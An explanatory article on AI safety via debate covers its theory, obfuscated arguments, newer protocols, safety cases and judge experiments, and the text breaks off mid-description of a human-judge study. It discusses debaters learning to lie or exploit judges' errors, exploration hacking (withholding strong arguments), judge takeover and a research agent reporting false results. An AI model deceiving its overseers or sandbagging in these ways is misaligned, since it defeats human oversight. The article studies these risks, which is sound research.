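# AI safety via debate: will trained debaters learn to persuade instead of telling the truth?

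## How AI debate is meant to reward honesty

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines each system's reward. Only the debaters learn during the game. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

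Debate was meant to address a weakness in training from human feedback. Developers commonly show people a model's outputs, ask which ones are better, and adjust the model to match their preferences. This works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Someone who cannot follow a proof of several thousand pages cannot reliably judge it, and a model trained on unreliable judgments may learn to produce work that merely looks right. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Geoffrey Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate grew out of attempts to break complex questions into smaller ones that a language model could answer honestly.

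### The game

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one debater wins only if the other loses. The judge's instruction can be simple, such as to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing".

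Training uses self-play, in which copies of one model argue both sides. Self-play had already produced superhuman Go players, and it suits debate because it keeps the opponents roughly equal, whereas a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. As the model improves, so does its opponent, so the task gets harder at about the pace the model can handle. After training, the developer can skip the debate and ask the model for its answer.

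In AI debate, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, so neither is assigned the false side. Lawyers and competitive debaters, by contrast, often have to defend a position someone else chose. The proposal therefore depends on whether lying is rewarded. Irving and colleagues' central bet was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If they are right, a false statement gives the opponent a chance to win by refuting it, and lying earns less and less reward as training continues. They regarded the claim as an empirical one that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

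### From a large argument to a small claim

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would favor Bob. Alice then objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer, Bob wins.

The vacation debate leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, such as cost, beaches and the time of year. The full argument is a tree that branches wherever a debater could have said something else, and a debate follows a single path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose the strongest moves available. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot evaluate the moves of two professionals but can count the score at the end, which is a reasonable guide to who played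 better. The rules of debate have to be strict so that debaters have reason to make their strongest moves. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, and one exposed flaw should be enough to lose even for a debater whose other points were good.

Irving and colleagues show the narrowing more exactly with prime numbers. The judge wants to know how many primes are in a huge range, and can test individual numbers but not all of them. In a smaller example, with the numbers from 1 to 16, the correct count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). If Alice claims seven, she must say how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. At least one of these counts must be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice must then split that count between the two halves of its range.

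| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 6 | 7 |
| 9–16 | 2 | 3 |
| 13–16 | 1 | 2 |
| 15–16 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 alone | 0 | 1 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. The judge's only other task is to confirm that Alice's figures add up. Each step halves the range, so even a billion numbers would take only about thirty steps. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob would have had no false claim to point to.

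### What the formal result assumes

The same idea applies far beyond counting. A procedure H can take the place of the human judge, returning true or false in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. On its own, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If one debater may supply evidence x, H can settle any question whose solution is easy to check once found. If an opponent may then answer with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all".

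When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. Irving and colleagues proved that for each of these problems there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play gives the right answer. They called the result an analogy and did not expect real machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

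The judge does not need to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that inspecting a number of bits proportional to log n is enough, where n is the length of the input. One debater writes out an entire computation, the other points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to inspect at most 23 bits.

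This holds only if the judge rules correctly on the last small claim, the debaters have unlimited computation, and they play optimally, and any one of these conditions can fail on its own.

The theory treats the judge as limited but free of error. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggested that debate amplifies a judge's existing tendencies, so careful judges would reach correct answers to questions far beyond their unaided ability, while biased judges would get even more biased debates. Debate would then work only above some threshold of judging ability, though the paper describes this as an intuition.

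Theorists have made more progress on reducing the computation an honest debater needs. In the 2018 protocol, an honest debater may have to work through exponentially many steps to know which part of a claim is false. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation, but these protocols cover a narrower class of problems. Outside that class, a dishonest debater may be able to use an obfuscated argument, a long, false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

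The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids that danger for problems that break down stably, meaning that a few errors among the parts do not change the overall answer. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the claim is false, she has misreported at least 17, because at most 49 really support it. Bob then has about a one in four chance of catching a misreported paper by picking one of the 66 at random, and repeating this a few times makes detection likely. But if Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper would flip the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that Alice's case is that fragile. For stable problems, Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it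 serves a debater best whatever the opponent does.

### Equilibrium and training

Even a dominant strategy helps only if the debaters learn to play it. "Optimal play" is usually defined as an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater could gain by switching to any other strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "equilibrium" to a debater's whole policy, the rule that governs its statements across all debates. A debater that could do better by arguing in an entirely different way is not at equilibrium, however long it has trained.

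Gradient training offers a weaker assurance. A developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and has copies of it debate each other. After each batch of debates, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that should raise its reward. Many such steps can turn a poor debater into a strong one, but each step depends only on how small changes to the current policy would affect the reward. Training can therefore settle on a policy where every small change lowers a debater's reward, even though some large change would raise it.

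Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call such a resting point a local equilibrium. Their paper sketches the argument a developer would have to make before relying on a system trained by debate. One step in that argument is that the local equilibrium is also, approximately, a global one. They concede that they have no good evidence to rule out training getting stuck. They guess that the greater danger is exploration hacking, a model's failure to try certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them.

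In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory analyzed the debate game but largely ignored how debaters learn to play it. They construct a small example in which what a debater learns can differ from what analysis of the game predicts. Every round poses the same yes-or-no question, and a proposing debater chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always rules for the truth when the proposer uses the first argument, but when the proposer uses the second, the ruling depends entirely on the opponent's reply. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and changes it only after a loss.

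One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the opponent's reply happens to support that answer, the proposer wins and repeats the same wrong answer and argument in every later round. The opponent's reply seems like a mistake, but it counts as optimal under the standard measure of worst-case losses, because an opponent facing a perfect proposer loses every round whatever it does. Scoring the opponent only on losses it could have avoided fixes this case, reducing the expected number of wrong answers to at most 1.5, but it doesn't fix every case. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while a cooperating pair would be wrong at most once. These models have no neural networks or gradients, so they can't be used to estimate how often real training would fail, but they do show that debaters can fail to find an honest winning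 strategy even when one exists.

### How hopeful the proposers were

Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, and that some form of gradient descent would come close to one. They also hoped that debaters near an equilibrium would make mistakes without trying to mislead, but admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". They knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play. One failure they imagined was a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because there are none to expose. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

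"AI safety via debate" (2018) also acknowledges that people tend to accept conclusions they already believe, and that a judge may be unable to follow an argument built on unfamiliar concepts. It grants that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. The paper considers the obvious alternative, rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, to be worse because the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies.

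"AI safety via debate" reports one machine experiment, which used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The gains were this large only when the dishonest debater had to name a false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games.

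The debaters in this experiment chose their pixels by searching ahead through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge, and did not learn. The result is therefore evidence that honesty has an advantage under near-optimal play in a very simple game, but it does not show whether training would find such play. OpenAI's public announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), described the experiments as quite preliminary, expressed the belief that debate or something like it "could eventually help", and warned that nothing guaranteed optimal play or correct statements.

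Supporters of AI debate later made a broader case for it on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place. They responded in part to the complaint that debates between people seldom reach the truth. Human debaters overlook a great deal and human judges forgive small errors, they argued, so one exchange reveals little about the arguments nobody made. They thought it fairer to compare AI debate to a contest in which a debater can consult a team of experts before every statement but loses the whole debate if one mistake is exposed.

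Supporters also cite the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who hold that human reasoning evolved largely for persuading others and assessing what they say. People still use it to do science, which suggests that reasoning can lead to the truth even when the incentives favor winning. But philosophers argued for many centuries and made little progress outside mathematics. Progress sped up once people began testing predictions, which the simple debate game does not include.

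The most persuasive part of the case for debate is that it could be valuable without drawing out everything a model knows. It would only need to make answers reliable enough to expose a catastrophic plan, or to let AI systems help with the research needed for better safety methods.

Sceptics doubt that debate would achieve even this much, for two reasons. Training may settle on dishonest play before it reaches an equilibrium in which honesty wins. Judges may also reward persuasion over truth, so that the debaters that win most often are those that learned to exploit the judges' mistakes.

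## Can training settle on dishonest arguments?

Training may settle on a strategy that misleads the judge if no small change to that strategy would improve the debater's reward. Debate can have such a local optimum even if honesty is the winning strategy at every equilibrium.

### A lie that small steps cannot dislodge

A small game with invented numbers illustrates this. A proposer either lies or answers honestly, and a critic attacks the answer with vague objections, a half-developed refutation or a full one.

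| Critic's reply | Lie wins | Honest answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vague objections | 60% | 50% |
| Half-developed refutation | 70% | 50% |
| Full refutation | 20% | 50% |

The half-developed refutation does worst against a lie because it commits the critic to details it cannot yet defend.

An honest proposer and a critic that fully refutes lies are at equilibrium, because lying would lower the proposer's win rate from 50% to 20%, and the critic wins half its debates against an honest answer whatever it does. No equilibrium includes lying, because if the proposer sometimes lied, the critic would do best to refute the lies fully, and the proposer would then do better to stop lying.

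Suppose training starts with a proposer that lies and a critic that makes vague objections, and the critic wins 40% of the time. A full refutation would win 80% of the time, but the critic learns gradually, and a half-developed refutation wins only 30%. Training therefore pushes the critic back toward vague objections. It doesn't push the proposer toward honesty either, since honesty would cut the proposer's win rate from 60% to 50%.

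Training stays stuck on dishonest arguments only while the critic never produces a full refutation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a critic might occasionally produce one and win, and training would then make full refutations more common. Once the critic gave them in more than a quarter of debates, and vague objections in the rest, training would reward honesty more than lying. Training is therefore most likely to stay stuck when a full refutation takes many correct steps in a row and none of them helps on its own.

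### Are convincing lies absent, or only hard to find?

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski ran into a related problem while trying to build a simpler case for debate in a LessWrong post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Demski starts by assuming that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it, and that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. If debaters can find these defeaters, they can expose false arguments, and honesty is an equilibrium.

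But good arguments might also have rebuttals that fool the judge. If they all do, honest and dishonest arguments may be equally open to attack, and the game may have many equilibria. Demski hoped that different scoring would help. A debater would gain one point for a convincing rebuttal, lose two if the opponent rebutted it, and be free to concede without losing more points. If the penalty were only one point, a losing debater should always try one more lie, because the debate might end before the opponent could answer. If the debate ends there with probability *p*, the lie gains *p* points on average. Under Demski's scoring it gains 2*p* − 1, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half.

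Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that no scoring rule could make honesty the only equilibrium if every argument had a convincing rebuttal. Debaters learn only which statements win, so nothing in such a game would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski's rule could even backfire, with the first debater lying and the second conceding because an honest rebuttal would risk a two-point loss to another lie. Shah thought debate had to assume that at least some honest arguments have no convincing rebuttal.

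Demski preferred a weaker assumption, that misleading rebuttals might always exist but be harder to find during training. This assumption is about what debaters learn rather than about the equilibrium. In its best version, Demski suggested, debaters that have become honest are in a "basin" because clumsy lies lose. A debater could then benefit from lying only if it managed to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step".

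The same reasoning can count against debate. In the toy game, the lie survives because the critic would have to learn the whole skill of refutation in one step. Gradual learning tends to preserve whatever the debaters already do, so a basin of attraction around honesty keeps them honest only if training reaches it before a dishonest one.

The two assumptions also differ in how long debate would keep working. More capable debaters may find misleading rebuttals if these are only hard to find, but not if none exist. In the first case, Demski accepted that nothing would separate an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one for sufficiently smart players. Demski became somewhat less confident in debate because the argument about training rested on assumptions that seemed "difficult to gain confidence in". Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could lead to honest debaters in practice, but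 neither had evidence of how large the difference is.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the toy game, a full refutation exists for the critic to learn, but a critic facing an obfuscated argument may be unable to find one. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They changed the rules to block several dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the new rules for AI debaters let an opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

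One simple example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater can run a primality test, which shows that the number has such factors without finding them, and can prove that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor RSA-2048, and nobody has published a feasible way to do that.

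The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that some step is wrong, without saying which. Spot checks help the judge very little, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the dishonest one. If one step in 10,000 is false, ten random checks find it in only one debate in a thousand.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this lie to work. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors, so a failure to find errors in the proof is stronger evidence than a failure to find factors. They worried more about the physics questions, because they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments there. Honest arguments were long too, and some reached around 30 steps before they were half written out. For the honest side to win, the judge often had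 to be at least 99% confident about a final step.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show an enormous argument was trustworthy by examining small parts of it. "We now believe this hope was overly optimistic," they wrote. If the honest debater has limited computation, the judge can trust essentially only the conclusions that debater has enough computation to verify. An argument then has to be small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

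Obfuscation is a deeper problem than the trap in the toy game, where more varied attempts could eventually find a full refutation. More variety doesn't help when debaters are incapable of producing any refutation. Lying might then be an equilibrium among the strategies that real debaters can carry out.

### Prover-estimator debate

One reply was to stop requiring the critic to find the flaw. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her case into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each subclaim is. Alice picks one subclaim for further debate, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, a human judge rules on a claim small enough to check directly.

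In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates differ from his previous ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other. In the last round, the human ruling replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob's score is always the opposite of Alice's.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. She divides the range that must contain the smaller factor into ten parts and says that each part is empty. Bob can report that she is wrong because exactly one part holds the factor, but he cannot tell which, so he gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice does not know where the factor is either. If she always says that 90% is too low, she gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points one time in ten, for an average of zero.

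*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result and corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability. Under the new definition, an argument is stable to degree ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the errors change the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Suppose nine pieces of evidence decide a question by majority and six support the answer. The result changes only if at least two of those six are wrong, so ρ is 3. If all nine must hold, like the steps of a proof, one error is enough to change the result, so ρ is 9.

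An honest Alice needs a stable argument to be sure of winning. If her argument is unstable, Bob could reach a false conclusion by biasing the estimate for each subclaim only slightly, and Alice may lose even though she is right. Instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice, so it can make the protocol reject true answers but not reward false ones.

Honesty in this protocol is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply. Alice leads because Bob's best estimates depend on how she argues. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply.

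Extra updates for the critic would solve the problem in the toy game if they led it to its best reply, since a lie wins only 20% of the time against a full refutation. But they do not help if every small step pushes the critic back toward vague objections. Similarly, the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs only modestly more computation than Alice, provided she splits each claim into few parts, but it does not show that training would find him. Constructing him as the proof does requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

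Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. The original difficulty was telling them apart from honest arguments that are just as long and fragile. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting both kinds, but then loses the true conclusions that the honest ones support. Barnes thought the problem might still be rare in practice, because debaters may usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in the earlier human experiments might also have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

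Barnes's objection is about how useful the protocol is. Prover-estimator debate replaces some wrong answers with no answer. How much this limits its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues wrote a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI company using a research agent inside a sealed data center, where the agent might sabotage the work by reporting false results. The first of their four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. If training has not reached one, a proof that honesty wins at equilibrium does not apply to the trained model.

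This first claim has three parts. First, an efficient pair of models that plays close to equilibrium must exist, which a mathematical proof could establish. Second, training must have settled, which a developer could judge partly from shrinking gains in reward. Third, it must have settled near a global equilibrium, which is the hardest part to show. Rewards also stop rising at the lie in the toy game, so a plateau doesn't show that training has found a global equilibrium. Plateaus occur in real training too. Accuracy leveled off in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), and the cause is still unknown. Buhl and colleagues cite results for games simple enough to write out as a table as evidence that training can reach the right equilibrium in a reasonable time, but they call this evidence weak.

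They therefore ask for exploration guarantees, evidence that a model is not passing up large rewards from strategies it has not tried. Without such evidence, a developer could miss exploration hacking, such as a debater holding back a strong counterargument. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Exploration Hacking* that exploration hacking is a possible failure of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models.

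Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust exploration guarantees, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their case. One of their ideas is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence she was not exploration hacking. Another idea is to draw many attempts from a trusted model and use the best score to estimate how much reward a debater should have been able to find.

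In the toy game, the two tests might give different results. Freezing the liar and training the critic in the same small steps would leave the liar's reward unchanged, which would be falsely reassuring. Sampling many attempts would reveal the problem if at least one was a full refutation. Both tests are useful only if the judge rewards the right things, because a model that explores thoroughly under a flawed judge may find more of the judge's mistakes.

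### Making honesty a dominant strategy

Li and colleagues removed the leader and follower in their October 2026 protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks one of her subclaims at random for the next round.

Bob uses the structure of Alice's argument to calculate the odds of picking each subclaim. If her answer is false and ρ is 3, he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false subclaim. This holds against any dishonest Alice, so Bob doesn't need to adapt to the way she argues.

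This should make training easier because each debater has one best strategy that stays the same, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best reply can change with every update to Alice. The developer no longer has to keep Bob's training ahead of Alice's. Bob's part is also simple enough for an ordinary computer program to play, at least in the formal version. Li and colleagues write that training for this kind of equilibrium is "much more stable and tractable" in practice, but they report no training runs.

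The protocol covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. The number of questions must grow at least in proportion to ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument. With five levels and a ρ of 3, that is 3⁵, or 243. If all nine subclaims must hold at every level, it is 9⁵, or 59,049, which is the number of final claims in the whole argument, so debate saves little over checking them all.

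Even when a debater has a dominant strategy, the steps toward it may lower the debater's reward. In the toy game, the critic's dominant strategy is a full refutation, which does at least as well as any other reply whether or not the proposer lies, but training in small steps doesn't reach it.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice is the debater more likely to get stuck arguing dishonestly. With five levels and a ρ of 3, Bob might catch a lying Alice in only one debate in 243. An honest Alice who always finds stable arguments wins every debate, but her win rate may be less than half a percentage point higher than the liar's. While she is still learning to argue honestly, Alice will sometimes offer an argument that is too fragile and lose at once. If this happens in even one debate in a hundred, she may win less often than a practiced liar, and training would push her back toward lying. Repeating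 each debate about 730 times would raise the chance of catching the liar to 95%, but it would also give an honest beginner many more chances to make this mistake.

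## Do judges reward truth or persuasion?

Debaters learn whatever wins the judge's verdict, so even if training goes perfectly and both reach an equilibrium, they will tell the truth only if the judge rewards it.

A judge's random mistakes do little harm. If a judge flips a coin in one debate out of five and rules correctly in the rest, the honest side still wins 90% of the time. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a debater can learn to cause them. If a judge believes any claim that comes with a precise statistic, a liar can keep winning by inventing statistics.

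Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) make "good human input" one of the conditions for relying on debate. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists reasons that input might be bad, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

### A judge from 1800

In an exchange on LessWrong, a sceptic compared the judge to someone from the year 1800 who must decide whether a time traveler played the video game Fortnite that day. The traveler has to argue that electricity, computers and the internet exist, against an opponent who knows just as much about them. The sceptic thought debate relied on six assumptions, and a defender of debate responded to each one.

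The first was that any difficult idea breaks down into parts a judge can check in a reasonable time. The defender replied that the judge needs to check only the small claim that the debate narrows to. In this case, that might be whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other.

The second assumption was that people can understand the idea at all. The defender thought people could understand almost anything given a billion years, and that debate can reach the same answer much sooner. But the defender accepted that judges need some minimum ability, which dogs lack and people might lack too. The sceptic dropped both objections. Another reader later pointed out that a judge still has to understand the words in the final claim, and that some mathematical concepts take years to learn. Debaters might avoid this problem by stating only the one property of the concept that matters.

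The third and fourth assumptions were that judges mean well and are impartial. A bored judge might rule early to finish sooner, and a judge in a group might avoid an unpopular conclusion. The defender answered that the judges would be developers checking their own AI system, so they would have good reason to want the truth. The sceptic largely accepted this answer, though it addresses only judges' motives, and judges who want the right answer still make mistakes.

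The fifth assumption was that a true explanation is easier to defend than a simple false one. The defender argued that the opponent can reject the simple explanation by showing that it implies something false. The sceptic mostly agreed but remained less sure that even the smartest judges would reach the most rational answer.

The defender and the sceptic argued longest over the sixth assumption, that the AI is not deceptive. The defender denied that debate assumes this, because each debater gains by exposing the other's deception. The sceptic then proposed a case in which accepted physics is wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater must overturn everything the judge believes about physics, while the dishonest one can repeat the textbook. The defender conceded that lying would win a short debate, but argued that in a longer one the honest debater could first point out where the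 textbook fails and then introduce the new theory gradually.

This persuaded the sceptic, who became more confident in debate. Both agreed that debate's success depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a refutation works only if the judge can still take it in. Critics warn that one debater's words could take over a judge, much as an attacker can use a software bug to take over a computer. If that happened, the other debater could not undo the damage by talking.

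Another sceptic worried that both debaters would try to trick the judge into running code that seizes control and declares a winner, so neither would offer much protection against the other. The sceptic proposed sealing the judge in a room and ending the debate when the judge leaves. The sceptic thought poor judging was a smaller problem, because developers could keep adjusting the rules until the verdicts improved. The reply was that safety also depends on good judging, because if debate cannot produce useful honest answers, people would again have to supervise a much smarter system on their own.

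### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate whose rules allow for some systematic human errors. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false. The debate puts questions to a human, and Bob may replace up to a small fraction ε of the human's answers with any he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many wrong answers.

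Bob has to commit to his replacements in advance, but a full list would be far too long to write down. The proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start and ask it whether to reject the human's answer to each question. Random checks confirm that the copy does not reject too many answers.

The fraction of questions that people answer wrongly depends heavily on which questions are counted. People may answer only one in a thousand ordinary questions wrongly, but trained debaters could steer every debate toward the ones they get wrong. A developer can see which questions the debaters ask, but still has to assume how often people answer those questions wrongly.

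Readers asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the case. Those who replied suggested having larger teams of experts recheck some answers, or raising ε until debate stops being useful and then lowering it a little. The second method sets ε near the highest value at which debate is still useful, which may be lower than safety requires.

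Judge hacking means winning a debate by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

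Diversity among judges matters because voting cancels only the mistakes they don't share. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 71% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each judge's chance of being right on some question to 40%, the majority is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

### Experiments with hidden evidence

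In early experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one or two turns on QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debates did not make judges more accurate.

Later experiments had better results with information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer unopposed. If the consultant presents no evidence against the answer, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present any such evidence.

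Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in this arrangement. They then counted the causes of wrong verdicts, some of which had more than one. The most common was the correct debater's poor choice of quotations, counted 67 times, compared with 26 for failure to answer the opponent and 25 for inattentive judges. This supports the optimistic view, because better debaters might avoid most of these losses.

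Debate looked more promising in both experiments than in the earlier ones, but the judge's job is unusually simple when only the debaters can read the text, because a debater can settle a dispute by quoting the right sentence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, and that part doesn't show that debate helps a judge evaluate an argument that is hard to follow.

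*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, AI judges were not consistently more accurate with a debate than when they answered directly. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

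Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. Better debaters may not help much with that kind of mistake. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

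These experiments did not measure what judges believed beforehand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared how judges with mainstream and sceptical views assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate again did better than consultancy, but the gain for human judges was smaller than Carro and colleagues found a year later.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

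Elasky and colleagues tried to explain why the results had been so uneven. In their version of debate, one AI model proposes a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, says whether the solution is right. The critic may agree, so neither side has to defend a claim it considers false. A weaker model then judges the solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Computers could check the answers to both.

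Judges' scores depended on how well they recognized both correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The table shows how many more points judges scored with a critic than under consultancy, and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarizing what they were told.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
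|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges also checked less of the work themselves once a critic had spoken. Neither problem occurred without the other, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and one of the gains fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions.

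Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who also read the rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a single independent critique could therefore replace a full debate when the aim is only to label an answer. They did not test whether rebuttals are useful during training.

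### Human judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) tested human judges on scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded early research into them. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judges chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

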